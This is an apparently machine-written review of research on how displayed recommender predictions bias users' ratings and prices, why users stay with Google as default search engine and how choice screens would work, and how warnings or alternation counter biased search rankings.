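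They also conclude that people rely less on a system that seems unreliable, because the gap was not statistically significant when the prediction was tentative. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they did not report comparing the two gaps directly. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the gaps. They report a d of 0.16 for the tentative prediction, but their averages imply about 0.27.

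The second experiment used a real recommender, trained on ratings from the first. For each participant, it picked a programme they hadn't seen and that it predicted they would give between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Each of the 197 participants saw either the true prediction, a prediction 1.5 stars above or below it, or no prediction. The researchers subtracted the true prediction from each person's rating and called the result "rating drift".

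Average drift was +0.40 stars after an inflated prediction and −0.12 after a deflated one, a gap of 0.52 (d = 0.53). It was +0.13 after a true prediction and +0.14 with no prediction. True predictions therefore didn't shift ratings on average, although they could still have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

The third experiment tested whether the pull grew in proportion to the distortion. Sixty-one people each rated 50 jokes, giving the recommender enough data to predict how they would rate other jokes. They then rated 40 more jokes with predictions beside them. Ten of the predictions were unaltered, and the researchers had raised or lowered the other 30 by between half a star and one and a half stars.

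| Shift in the prediction | Average rating drift |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

Each extra star in the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars, and the researchers found no significant departure from a straight line. The correlation between how far a prediction was shifted and how far a person's rating drifted averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so the distorted predictions apparently didn't pull everyone's ratings.

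*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same researchers, gives the general size of the effect as 0.35 stars for each star of difference in the prediction. It is better to treat this as the figure for jokes, because the effect was smaller in the television experiments. Those compared predictions three stars apart, so their gaps of 0.70 and 0.52 stars amount to 0.23 and 0.17 for each star of difference. The effect may be smaller for television because people have firmer opinions about a programme they have watched for 20 minutes than about a joke, or because they are less influenced when they rate one item than when they rate dozens in a row.

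### Paying more for a song

Ratings may shift because a prediction changes how people use the scale, even if it doesn't change how much they liked the programme. Someone who mildly enjoyed a sitcom may not know whether it deserves three stars or three and a half, and may use the prediction to decide.

The researchers addressed this problem by asking for prices instead of stars. In the three experiments of *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), students saw star ratings beside digital songs and named a price for each, from 0 to 99 cents. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, 169 students took part across the three experiments. In the first, the star ratings were random, but the students believed the system had calculated them from their tastes. In the second, the researchers distorted a real recommender's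 predictions. The third also used a real recommender, but students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

| Experiment | Extra price per star shown | Extra price per star of true predicted liking |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 3.6 cents | 6.3 cents |
| Distorted predictions | 2.2 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Compulsory listening | 2.0 cents | 8.5 cents |

The last column shows how much more students offered for songs that the recommender actually predicted they would like. A false star raised offers by just over half as much as a true one in the first experiment and by about a quarter as much in the other two.

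Listening to the song first made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people not knowing what they are buying. The students also answered in cents, so they can't simply have copied the number of stars. But someone who knows exactly how much they like a song may still not know whether it is worth 20 cents or 25.

The effect sounds larger as a percentage. In MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers reported an effect of 12 to 17 per cent per star in the first experiment and 10 to 13 per cent in the second, and the 2022 review gives "almost 20%". These are percentages of low prices, since 2 to 4 cents is that large an increase only if students typically offered well under 50 cents. The experiments don't show that a false star would add 10 per cent to what people will pay for something expensive, such as a laptop.

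### How an error travels round the loop

Suppose that viewers would give a sitcom 3 stars on average if they saw no prediction, but the recommender wrongly predicts 4. With the slope from the joke experiment, the average rating becomes

3 + 0.35 × (4 − 3) = 3.35

Suppose the recommender uses this average as its prediction for the next group of viewers, who have the same tastes. The prediction's error has fallen from 1 star to 0.35. The second group's ratings are too high by 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 stars, the third group's by 0.04, and the error soon becomes negligible.

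The outcome is different if each round adds a new error of 1 star, for example because a retailer always inflates the prediction. In the second round, the recommender starts from 3.35 and the retailer adds 1, so viewers see 4.35. The table shows how far predictions and ratings exceed the true average of 3.

| Round | Prediction, error added once | Ratings, error added once | Prediction, error added every round | Ratings, error added every round |
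|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.54 |

With an error in every round, the excess in the prediction levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.54 stars, and the excess in the ratings at about 0.54. They level off because each group's real experience still counts for more than the number they see. The errors would grow without limit only if the slope were 1 or more.

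An error would last longer in a real recommender than in this one, which uses only the latest ratings. If this one averaged all the ratings so far, a single 1-star error would still inflate the prediction by 0.13 stars after five rounds of ratings, instead of 0.005.

The example also assumes that people keep watching the sitcom whatever its predicted rating. But a programme with an unfairly low prediction may lose its audience and never get the ratings that would correct the mistake. This may be why a computer simulation gave a less reassuring result. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) found that briefly distorting the predictions for even a few items changed what the simulated users consumed for a long time. Large biases did disproportionate harm, and less popular items were affected more. These results depend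 on how the researchers modelled the users, but they are a good reason not to assume that one-off errors always fade.

### Three harms

The researchers list three harms, which they credit Cosley and colleagues with identifying. The first is that predicted ratings contaminate the recommender's training data. Two people may both give a film 4 stars, one because she loved it and the other because he saw a prediction of 5. A recommender that treats them as having the same taste will give both worse suggestions.

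The second is that the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Developers commonly measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the ratings people later give. In the sitcom example, the prediction of 4 was wrong by a full star, but the viewers' average rating of 3.35 makes it look wrong by only 0.65.

This harm may be smaller in practice than the example suggests. In the joke experiment, the difference between the true prediction and the person's rating had a standard deviation of 0.97 stars when people saw the prediction and 1.07 when they didn't, a reduction of about 9 per cent rather than 35. In the second television experiment there was no reduction (0.96 and 0.94). Individual ratings vary for many reasons that a displayed number doesn't affect. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that showing predictions distorts the usual accuracy figures only modestly.

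The third harm is manipulation. The workshop paper notes that Netflix, when it rented out DVDs, filtered its recommendations by which films were available. A retailer could go further and inflate the predicted ratings of whatever it wanted to sell. Some customers would pay more, and their inflated ratings would make the false predictions look accurate.

### Changing how the prediction looks

In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), the same four researchers tested whether displaying predictions differently would weaken their pull on users' ratings. Participants rated jokes after seeing predictions in one of seven formats. Some predictions were one star too high and others one star too low, a difference of two stars. The table shows the resulting difference in participants' ratings, after adjusting for the true predictions.

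| Display | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary, such as thumbs up or down | 0.45 |

None of the displays removed the bias, but the binary one reduced it by more than 40 per cent compared with a precise number. Part of that reduction may have occurred because the binary display shows less information. A thumbs-up presumably looks the same whether the prediction is 3.8 or 4.8, so participants would not have seen some of the distortions.

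Vague displays of the predicted rating, whether numeric or graphic, pulled users' ratings about as strongly as precise ones (p = 0.39). This experiment therefore supports Bockstedt's claim in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* that removing the numbers reduced the bias considerably, but not the claim that "making them less specific" did so too.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the format of both the prediction and people's answers. The gaps were 0.79 and 0.70 stars when both were numeric or both were graphic, and 0.55 and 0.49 when the formats differed. Whether the prediction was numeric or graphic no longer made a clear difference. The graphics in the first experiment may therefore have reduced the gap partly because people were answering on a numerical scale. A site that predicts in stars could ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although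 it would learn less from each answer.

The 2022 review reports that recommending items without showing any rating is a more effective remedy. Lists of top recommendations had no discernible effect on people's later ratings unless they included predicted ratings. Labelling an item as a good match wasn't enough to change those later ratings. But removing only the personal prediction would probably help little if the site still showed the average rating from other users, because averages pulled people's ratings about as strongly. Showing both together had about the same effect as showing one.

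A site could also show the prediction while people are choosing and hide it when they rate. In the sitcom experiment, however, a prediction that people saw before the episode still affected their ratings at least 20 minutes later. According to the review, researchers know little about whether the effect lasts for a day or a week. If it fades quickly, a site could wait before asking for ratings, but people's memories of the film would fade too.

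### Correcting the ratings afterwards

If every rating moved by exactly 0.35 stars per star of error, a developer could reverse the effect:

corrected rating = (given rating − 0.35 × prediction) / 0.65

For the sitcom, this gives (3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 = 3, the correct answer. But if a viewer ignored the prediction and gave her true rating of 3 stars, the formula would wrongly change it to (3 − 1.4) / 0.65 ≈ 2.5. This would happen often, given how much people differed in the joke experiment. Dividing by 0.65 also increases random variation in the ratings by about half.

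More sophisticated methods face the same basic problem, because nobody knows what rating a person would have given without the prediction. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops* (2017) presents a method for estimating people's underlying preferences from a single snapshot of a site's ratings, without needing to know when people gave them. The method works only under certain assumptions about how the recommender influenced users, and researchers can't check its estimates directly against real data.

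Another method in the 2022 review assumes that people move towards earlier ratings that seem plausible but react against those far from the item's actual quality. The method improved rating predictions somewhat. If the assumption is right, the linear effect found in the joke experiment would not hold for distortions much larger than the 1.5 stars tested there.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) considered both correcting ratings afterwards and changing the interface, and emphasised preventing the bias when people give their ratings. That seems right, because a site that collects some ratings without showing a prediction doesn't have to guess how the prediction influenced each person. It could also use those ratings to check how well a correction works.

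### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is little field evidence on predicted ratings. Apart from Cosley's experiment, the main evidence comes from laboratory studies by the same four researchers. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates the feedback loop, so it can't show whether real users' ratings still shift as they did in the laboratory.

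The closest field tests changed site features other than predicted ratings. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Godinho de Matos and colleagues altered the number of "likes" shown beside films on a real video-on-demand service. The likes influenced what people did, but films that the researchers had promoted or demoted returned fairly quickly to their proper places as new likes came in. This fits the example of an error that enters the loop once and fades. But likes are other people's opinions, and the viewers had to choose and pay for the films, so the result may not apply to personal predictions.

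In a six-month experiment with more than 600,000 households, Zhang and colleagues randomly varied the prices of recommended films and their positions on the television screen. Higher prices put viewers off less when a film was in a prominent position, but this effect shrank over time, apparently because viewers learned that prominently placed films weren't always good. Laboratory participants had only one session to learn that a recommender was misleading them. A streaming service could run the missing long-term test of predicted ratings by randomly hiding its predictions from some users for several months, then comparing their ratings with those other users give the same films.

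## Changing the default search engine

Most web browsers come with Google as the default search engine, and few people change it. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. In 2024 a US court ruled that Google was a monopolist and that some of its conduct, including these deals, was anticompetitive. Google maintains that people use its search engine because it is better, and that they can easily switch to a competitor.

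In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out why people stay with Google. Some people may prefer it. Others may be put off by the trouble of changing the setting, which economists call a switching cost. Inattentive users never think about the setting, even if they would much prefer another search engine. People may also believe an alternative is worse than it is because they have never used it.

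### The groups and the browser extension

In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 2,354 desktop users installed a browser extension that logged when they searched, which search engine they used and which links they clicked, but not what they searched for. The extension also read the browser's history to identify which search engine they had used before the experiment.

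The results are based on 1,461 people who searched often enough, had one clear main search engine and kept the extension for two months. About 96 per cent of them used Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to the following groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | 52 |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 149 |
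| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 136 |
| Two-week switch | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 1,059 |

The 65 Bing users either made an active choice or received an offer of $10 to use Google for two weeks.

The researchers have ties to both Microsoft and Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied search logs for another part of the study. *Default Effects in Web Search* (Allcott, 2024), the trial's public registration, still listed the lead investigator's affiliation as Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research group funded by Microsoft. The findings don't consistently favour either company, and the researchers filed their analysis plan the month before they began collecting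 data.

### Asking people to choose

People who are made to choose a search engine have to think about the setting, and they get step-by-step help with changing it, which removes both inattention and the effort of switching. If either obstacle had been keeping many people from the search engine they wanted, many Google users should have switched to Bing.

Only 1.2 per cent did, or about two people out of 149. With so few people, the true figure could be as high as 5 per cent, which is still small. More than half of the Google users had said the browser's default was one of their reasons for using Google, yet nearly all chose Google when the researchers asked them to choose.

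When Bing users had to choose a search engine, 14 per cent switched to Google. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, and some Edge users apparently preferred Google but had never changed the setting. The percentage comes from only 32 people, so it is very imprecise.

These choices show what people think they prefer. A Google user who has never tried Bing may choose Google because of a mistaken belief about Bing, and the active-choice group can't reveal that.

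### Paying people to try Bing

Among Google users offered $1 to switch to Bing for two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31 per cent. It was 64 per cent among those offered $10 and 74 per cent among those offered $25. Many people were close to indifferent between the two, since a dollar was enough to make them switch, but about a quarter of searches were still made elsewhere even at $25.

In the main $10 group, 58 per cent of Google users switched to Bing. After two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again, with no money at stake, and 33 per cent of those who had switched kept Bing.

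Comparing this 33 per cent with the 1.2 per cent in the active-choice group would be misleading, because people who accept money to use Bing probably already dislike it less. A fairer comparison includes everyone in each group, whether or not they accepted the offer. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share was 22 per cent in the two-week group and 2.5 per cent in the active-choice group. Both groups had made a free choice with the same help, so the gap of about 20 percentage points must come from having used Bing.

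Among people who accepted $10, the average rating of overall quality also rose by 0.53 from −1.43, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). In an exit survey of some of the people who kept Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected.

However, 57 per cent said they had got used to it, and these people may have been right to expect that they wouldn't like Bing at first. Ratings of Bing's privacy also rose, by 0.47, although people learn little about how a company handles personal data from two weeks of searching. Part of the change may therefore be that people like a product more in general once it is familiar. Bing also gives regular users reward points worth up to $10 a month, which would appeal to people who take surveys for money.

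Bing users learned much less from trying Google. After they had been paid to use it for two weeks and had then chosen freely, Google's share among them was 16 per cent, about the same as the 18 per cent among those who had only made an active choice. Most had probably used Google before and already knew what it was like.

### Inattention or preference?

In the default-change group, 81 per cent of Google users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Nobody asked them to choose again after that, but they could change back whenever they liked, and the researchers had already shown them where to find the setting.

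Many of those who had accepted didn't change back. Bing's share among them was 66 per cent after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. The last figure is equivalent to about 37 per cent of the whole group (0.81 × 0.46). Across the whole group, Bing's average share of searches settled at a similar level, about 40 per cent, after four weeks.

In the exit survey, 38 per cent of the people who stayed with Bing said they wanted to keep using it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. If these answers are representative, about 14 per cent of the whole group stayed because they preferred Bing and about 16 per cent because of inertia.

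Comparing the groups gives a similar answer without relying on self-reports. Bing's share was 40 per cent in the default-change group and 22 per cent in the two-week group, whose members had to choose a search engine after trying Bing. The 18-point difference is roughly the share of people who used Bing without preferring it. The comparison is imperfect because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, and some of the additional people may have ended up liking Bing. But anyone who refused $10 for two weeks of Bing probably preferred Google fairly strongly.

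### The model of demand

Allcott and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people choose between Google and Bing, so that they could predict the effects of policies they couldn't test. In the model, each person has a taste for one or the other and a belief about the quality of each. People who are paying attention switch if they expect the benefit to exceed the switching cost. The researchers assume that people know the quality of their default search engine, may underestimate the alternative, and learn the alternative's true quality after using it for two weeks.

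It also divides people by whether they ever consider the search engine setting. Some never do, so they keep the default. The rest have an 82 per cent chance of considering it in any two-week period.

The researchers estimate that 34 per cent of people are persistently inattentive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 41 per cent. A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Just after the change of default, 77 per cent of the Chrome users in that group were using Bing. If nobody had paid attention, the figure would have stayed at 77. If everyone had, it should have fallen to about 21 per cent, the share who chose Bing after a two-week trial. It actually settled at about 40 per cent, so the inattentive share is

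(40 − 21) / (77 − 21) = 0.34

The estimated switching cost is only 0.4 cents per two-week period. This is a one-off cost spread over the time someone expects to use the browser, so over six years it would add up to about 60 cents. The estimate is low because so few people switched when the researchers removed the cost. In the exit survey, however, some people said that changing back was too much effort. In practice, it is hard to distinguish people who find switching too much effort from people who don't think about it.

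In the model, changing Chrome's default from Google to Bing would raise Bing's share from about 12 to 46 per cent, even if users' preferences stayed the same. An estimated 18 per cent of Chrome users would choose Bing if they knew both search engines well. With Google as the default, only the attentive 66 per cent of users can act on that preference, which gives Bing 0.66 × 18, or about 12 per cent. With Bing as the default, Bing would keep that share and gain the inattentive 34 per cent.

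### Reversing Bing's results

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people leave a search engine when its results get worse. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For about half of this group, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary links on every Bing page. It also removed most of the advertisements for half of the group, chosen in a separate random split.

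The table compares people who saw the normal and reversed orders, with advertisements left in place. It includes only those who accepted the offer.

| Measure | Normal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of Bing's overall quality | +0.54 | +0.16 |
| Change in rating of the relevance of its links | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| Click rate for all ordinary links | 34% | 27% |
| Click rate for the top link | 24% | 8% |
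| Average original rank of clicked links | 1.6 | 5.1 |

As in the experiments that swapped results, the order strongly affected clicks. People also noticed that the results were worse, but the reversal had no detectable effect on whether they kept using Bing. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2.

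This is weak evidence that quality doesn't matter. Only about a third of the people who tried Bing with its results in the normal order kept it, so a fall of 9 points would mean that reversing the order led roughly a quarter of the people who would otherwise have stayed to leave. The pattern across the smaller groups also looks like noise. Among Chrome users, the share who kept Bing was lower with reversed results than with normal ones when the advertisements were visible (16 per cent against 21), but slightly higher when the extension had removed them (17 against 15).

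A modest effect is still plausible, because many searches are easy. People who type a company's name to find its website, for example, can spot the right link wherever it appears. The court's 2024 ruling also cites internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue.

The ratings are more informative than the market shares. After two weeks of seeing Bing's results in reverse order, Google users rated the relevance of its links only slightly lower than they had before the experiment. They had therefore expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

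### How a default can bias a belief

Biased rankings and loaded headlines influence people through what they see, but a default can also influence people by keeping them from seeing the alternatives. Someone who has always used Google has almost no evidence about Bing, so nothing corrects a mistaken belief that Bing's links are poor. Similarly, someone who never opens a search result that is hidden by default can't discover that it was useful.

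A default can keep people with one search engine even when they are free to switch, know how to switch and are paying attention. The active-choice group met all three conditions, and nearly all its members chose Google. Judging by the two-week group, about a fifth of them would have chosen Bing if they had used it beforehand.

These people's beliefs are wrong in a consistent direction, but it is less clear that they reasoned badly. According to the model, the typical Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, while correcting everyone's beliefs and removing all the other obstacles would benefit Chrome users by only 61 cents a year on average. For most of them, testing their beliefs by trying Bing would therefore cost more than it is worth.

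The inattentive users show the default effect more clearly. Bing was supposed to be the default for two days, but some people kept it for two months even though they would have preferred Google and knew that they could change back.

### Choice screens, forced defaults and delayed choices

Regulators could require browsers to show a choice screen, which asks people to pick a search engine when they first use the browser. They could also take the default away from Google. Allcott and colleagues used their model to estimate how each policy would affect the US desktop market. They also estimated the effect of combining the two, with Bing as the default for two weeks before a choice screen appears.

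The last column of the table shows the change in consumer surplus under each policy, relative to the present situation. Consumer surplus here means the value in dollars that people get from having a search engine they like.

| Policy | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default on all browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
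| Bing as the default on all browsers, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| All obstacles and mistaken beliefs removed | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen on Chrome does little to reduce Google's share because most people still think they prefer Google. Making Bing the default shifts a large part of the market to Bing, but it leaves many inattentive people with a search engine they dislike. The delayed choice screen has people use Bing first and then lets them switch, which reduces Google's share by about 15 percentage points while leaving users almost no worse off. Allcott and colleagues had put the reduction at 16.7 points in a January 2025 version of the paper.

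The estimated loss of $73 depends heavily on assumptions. The researchers capped the strength of anyone's preference at $25 per two weeks, the largest payment they had offered. With a cap of $50, the loss rises to about $110, and the delayed choice screen leaves users 18 cents worse off instead of 6 cents better off. The researchers also assumed that inattentive people would stay with Bing indefinitely, although the experiment followed them for only two months. If some eventually switched back, the loss would be smaller.

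The estimate for the delayed choice screen assumes that people will use Bing long enough to judge it. In the experiment, participants were paid to keep using it. Without payment, a Google user who is sure that Bing is bad could change the default back on the first day and learn nothing about Bing's quality.

Most of the $5.92 in the last row would go to Edge users. Their estimated gain is about $42 a year each, mainly because some of them would switch from Bing to Google. A choice screen on every browser, including Edge, would therefore give users almost the whole benefit ($5.47) while slightly increasing Google's share, to 89.1 per cent. This estimate is based on very few Edge users, but it suggests that a policy can help users without weakening Google.

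Another proposed remedy is to make Google share its data on searches and clicks so that competitors can improve their results. In the model, data sharing leaves Google's market share unchanged, because people who never visit Bing wouldn't notice that it had improved. The researchers consider this part of their analysis more speculative.

### Evidence from Europe, Russia and Turkey

Choice screens have had similarly small effects in Europe. Google introduced one on Android phones in April 2019, after the European Commission ruled against the company. According to an appendix to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, the screen appeared when people first opened Google's app store after an update, and let them install additional search apps from a list of five. Google later replaced it with a version in which search engines had to pay for a place.

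Decarolis and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of measures targeting default search engines by comparing changes in search engines' market shares in countries with and without such measures. They found that the measures reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the difference partly to the details of each measure, the number of users it covered and the local market.

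Choice screens may work much better when people recognise an alternative they have used before, and the Russian result fits this idea. Russia also used a choice screen, according to a VoxEU article by the same economists, but Russians already knew a strong domestic search engine, Yandex. The countries being compared differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't establish that familiarity made the difference.

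Economic theory gives reasons both for and against choice screens. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, argue that choice screens are probably best for users in the short run. When people choose freely, search engines have to compete harder and can't show as many advertisements or collect as much data. Allcott and colleagues left these reactions by search engines out of their model, so they may have underestimated the benefit. But Chen and Schwartz assume that people know how good each search engine is, and the experiment casts doubt on that assumption.

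Chen and Schwartz also warn that choice screens may harm users in the long run. If a search engine improves as more people use it, a weaker competitor needs users to catch up, but few people will choose it while it is worse. Splitting the defaults between two companies would give the weaker one more users. In their model, however, the split also lets both companies show more advertisements to people who are unlikely to switch.

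Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, distinguishes defaults that cover most users from those that cover only a few. A dominant company's broad defaults usually harm users, but narrow defaults can help a small competitor grow. He therefore doubts that regulators should use choice screens to abolish all defaults.

### The American remedies

In the United States, the trial judge chose a milder remedy. The September 2025 decision restricted some terms of Google's contracts but did not ban all payments for distribution, according to Inferse's *Google's Search Engine Deals* (2026). Vaheesan, who works for an institute that filed briefs in support of the government, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the court let Google keep its competitive weapons.

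Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers have asked the court to ban Google from paying to be the default on mobile phones (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

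The experiment provides limited evidence about the effects of such a ban. Allcott and colleagues use Bing as the default everywhere to approximate the effect of a ban. But about 95 per cent of their participants used Chrome, which Google owns, so Google doesn't have to pay anyone to be the default there. A ban on payments would mainly affect other companies' browsers and phones. Apple could also keep Google as the default without payment if it thought its customers preferred it.

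The experiment didn't include phones because parts of it couldn't be done on them. Switching may be harder on a phone, where the search bar is often built into the operating system. The participants were also younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general, although reweighting the sample by age, income and education didn't change the main conclusions. They were willing to do surveys for money, so they may have been unusually responsive to a $10 offer. They could choose only between Google and Bing, so the results may not apply to less well-known search engines or to AI chatbots.

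In *Competition by Design*, Kandula (2026) has since studied the question on phones. The experiment changes people's default settings and measures, after a delay, whether any change in their behaviour has lasted. It also records their opinions of the search engines' quality at each stage, to test whether phone users, too, think better of an alternative once they have used it.

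## Warnings, labels and hidden results as remedies

A search engine can try to counter a bias by warning that a ranking favours one candidate, labelling every result with the side it takes, or hiding articles that a user is likely to agree with. These remedies are nudges too, so they could mislead people if a search engine applied them wrongly or in its own interest.

Automatic nudges, such as moving a shop's cigarettes to a high shelf, change behaviour through effort and habit, so they can affect people who never think about them. The health warning on the packet is a reflective nudge, which gives people a reason and leaves them to act on it.

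Rieger and colleagues link this distinction to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory in which people respond either to the arguments in a message or to simple cues around it. Critics of automatic nudges call them paternalistic and say they undermine people's autonomy. Reflective nudges could make people rely more on mental shortcuts, because they give people more to think about during an already demanding task.

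### Telling voters that a ranking is biased

In their 2017 experiments, Epstein and colleagues tested whether a warning weakens the effect of a biased ranking on undecided voters. They used the 2015 British election, in which David Cameron and Ed Miliband competed to be prime minister. The 3,600 participants came from 39 countries, but 86 per cent were in the United States and 11 per cent in India.

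The researchers randomly divided 3,600 people into three experiments of 1,200. In each, 400 people saw a ranking that favoured Cameron, 400 saw one that favoured Miliband, and 400 saw results that alternated between the two. The first experiment had no alert. In the second, a banner with a caution symbol named the candidate whom the ranking favoured. The third added a notice beside every result showing which candidate that page favoured.

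The table combines the two biased groups in each experiment. Its last three columns are calculated from the published counts of people who changed their vote.

| Display | Manipulation power | Moved towards the favoured candidate | Moved away | Net change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 39.0% | 182 of 800 | 29 | 19.1 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 120 of 800 | 32 | 11.0 |
| Banner and notices | 13.8% | 102 of 800 | 50 | 6.5 |

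The detailed alert removed about two thirds of the effect. The reduction was similar on the 11-point preference scale, where the pro-Cameron and pro-Miliband groups moved apart during the search by 2.8 points without an alert, 1.8 with the banner and 1.1 with the detailed alert.

The banner alone did not clearly change which results people opened (p = 0.07), so it may have worked mainly by making them discount what they read. The detailed alert shifted clicks and reading time towards lower-ranked results, with a jump at the sixteenth, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. It apparently helped people find pages supporting that candidate.

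Epstein and colleagues suggest that people also pushed back against the attempt to persuade them, because the number who moved away from the favoured candidate rose from 29 to 50. But 50 people are only about 6 per cent of the biased groups. On the alternating page without an alert, a larger share moved towards each candidate, about 10 per cent towards Cameron and 13 per cent towards Miliband. The rise may therefore just mean that the ranking influenced people less and more of them were changing their minds for other reasons.

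It is also unclear whether noticing the bias protected anyone. Asked whether anything about the results had bothered them, 8 per cent of people who saw no alert mentioned bias, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the banner and 23 per cent of those who saw the detailed alert. Without an alert, manipulation power was higher among people who mentioned bias (67.9 per cent) than among the rest (36.8 per cent). The researchers suggest that these people took the bias as a sign that the candidate must be good. They conclude that awareness reduces the effect when an alert is present, but with the detailed alert, manipulation power was still slightly higher among people who mentioned bias (15.9 per cent) than among the rest (13.3 per cent).

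All the alerts were true, so it is unclear how people used them. Someone who reads that a ranking favours Cameron may become more careful, or may work out which answer the experimenter considers biased and avoid it. A false alert on an alternating page would help to show how far people follow a warning without checking it.

Vague warnings may have little effect on their own. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues in which half of the search results opposed vaccination. A general warning about misleading information hardly affected people's knowledge or attitudes unless it came with clear facts about vaccines.

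### What alternating the results requires

Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results eliminated the effect. On the alternating page without an alert, 52 people switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net change of about 3 percentage points. The result follows partly from how the effect is defined, because an alternating page has no favoured candidate for votes to shift towards.

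Alternation also didn't stop people from changing their votes. About 23 per cent of those who saw the alternating page did so, compared with 26 per cent of those who saw a biased ranking without an alert, but the changes in the alternating group nearly cancelled each other out.

Alternating results between sides requires knowing which side each page favours. In this experiment, four people rated every page on a scale from −5 (favours Cameron) to 5 (favours Miliband), and the researchers kept the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each candidate. A search engine's operator would need such ratings for every page and every disputed question. The operator would also have to decide what the sides are, which is harder for a question about zoos or a three-way election than for a choice between two people.

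Splitting search results equally between two sides can mislead people when a question has a correct answer. If a search engine alternated between "yes" and "no" results for "does cinnamon help diabetes?", half of them would be wrong. Even on a debated topic, one side may have more evidence or better sources, and strict alternation would hide this.

Alerts also depend on knowing each page's viewpoint. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would use language software to detect bias and insert warnings. They add that classifying whole news outlets would be simpler than classifying individual pages but less precise, since one newspaper can publish articles on both sides.

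### Hiding results that people agree with

Obfuscation means hiding an item behind a warning until the user clicks to see it, as social networks do with suspected misinformation. In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) applied it to web search to counter the searcher's own confirmation bias. They hid results that agreed with the participant's opinion behind a label that warned of confirmation bias and advised choosing another result. To see a hidden result, participants had to click a button stating that they were aware of the risk.

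Participants had strong or fairly strong opinions on whether milk is healthy, homework is beneficial, people should become vegetarian or students should wear school uniforms. Each person's page had twelve results in random order, six on each side of the question. For the first group, the page hid the four results that agreed most strongly with the participant. The second group's page had the same label but hid four results chosen at random. The third group saw an ordinary page.

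The 2021 paper reports 328 participants, while a 2024 article on the same experiment reports 282. Both figures are correct. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, left the page within a minute or had no strong opinion. Among the rest, 328 had clicked on a result or marked one as worth sharing. The analysis of clicks could include only the 282 of them who had clicked on at least one result.

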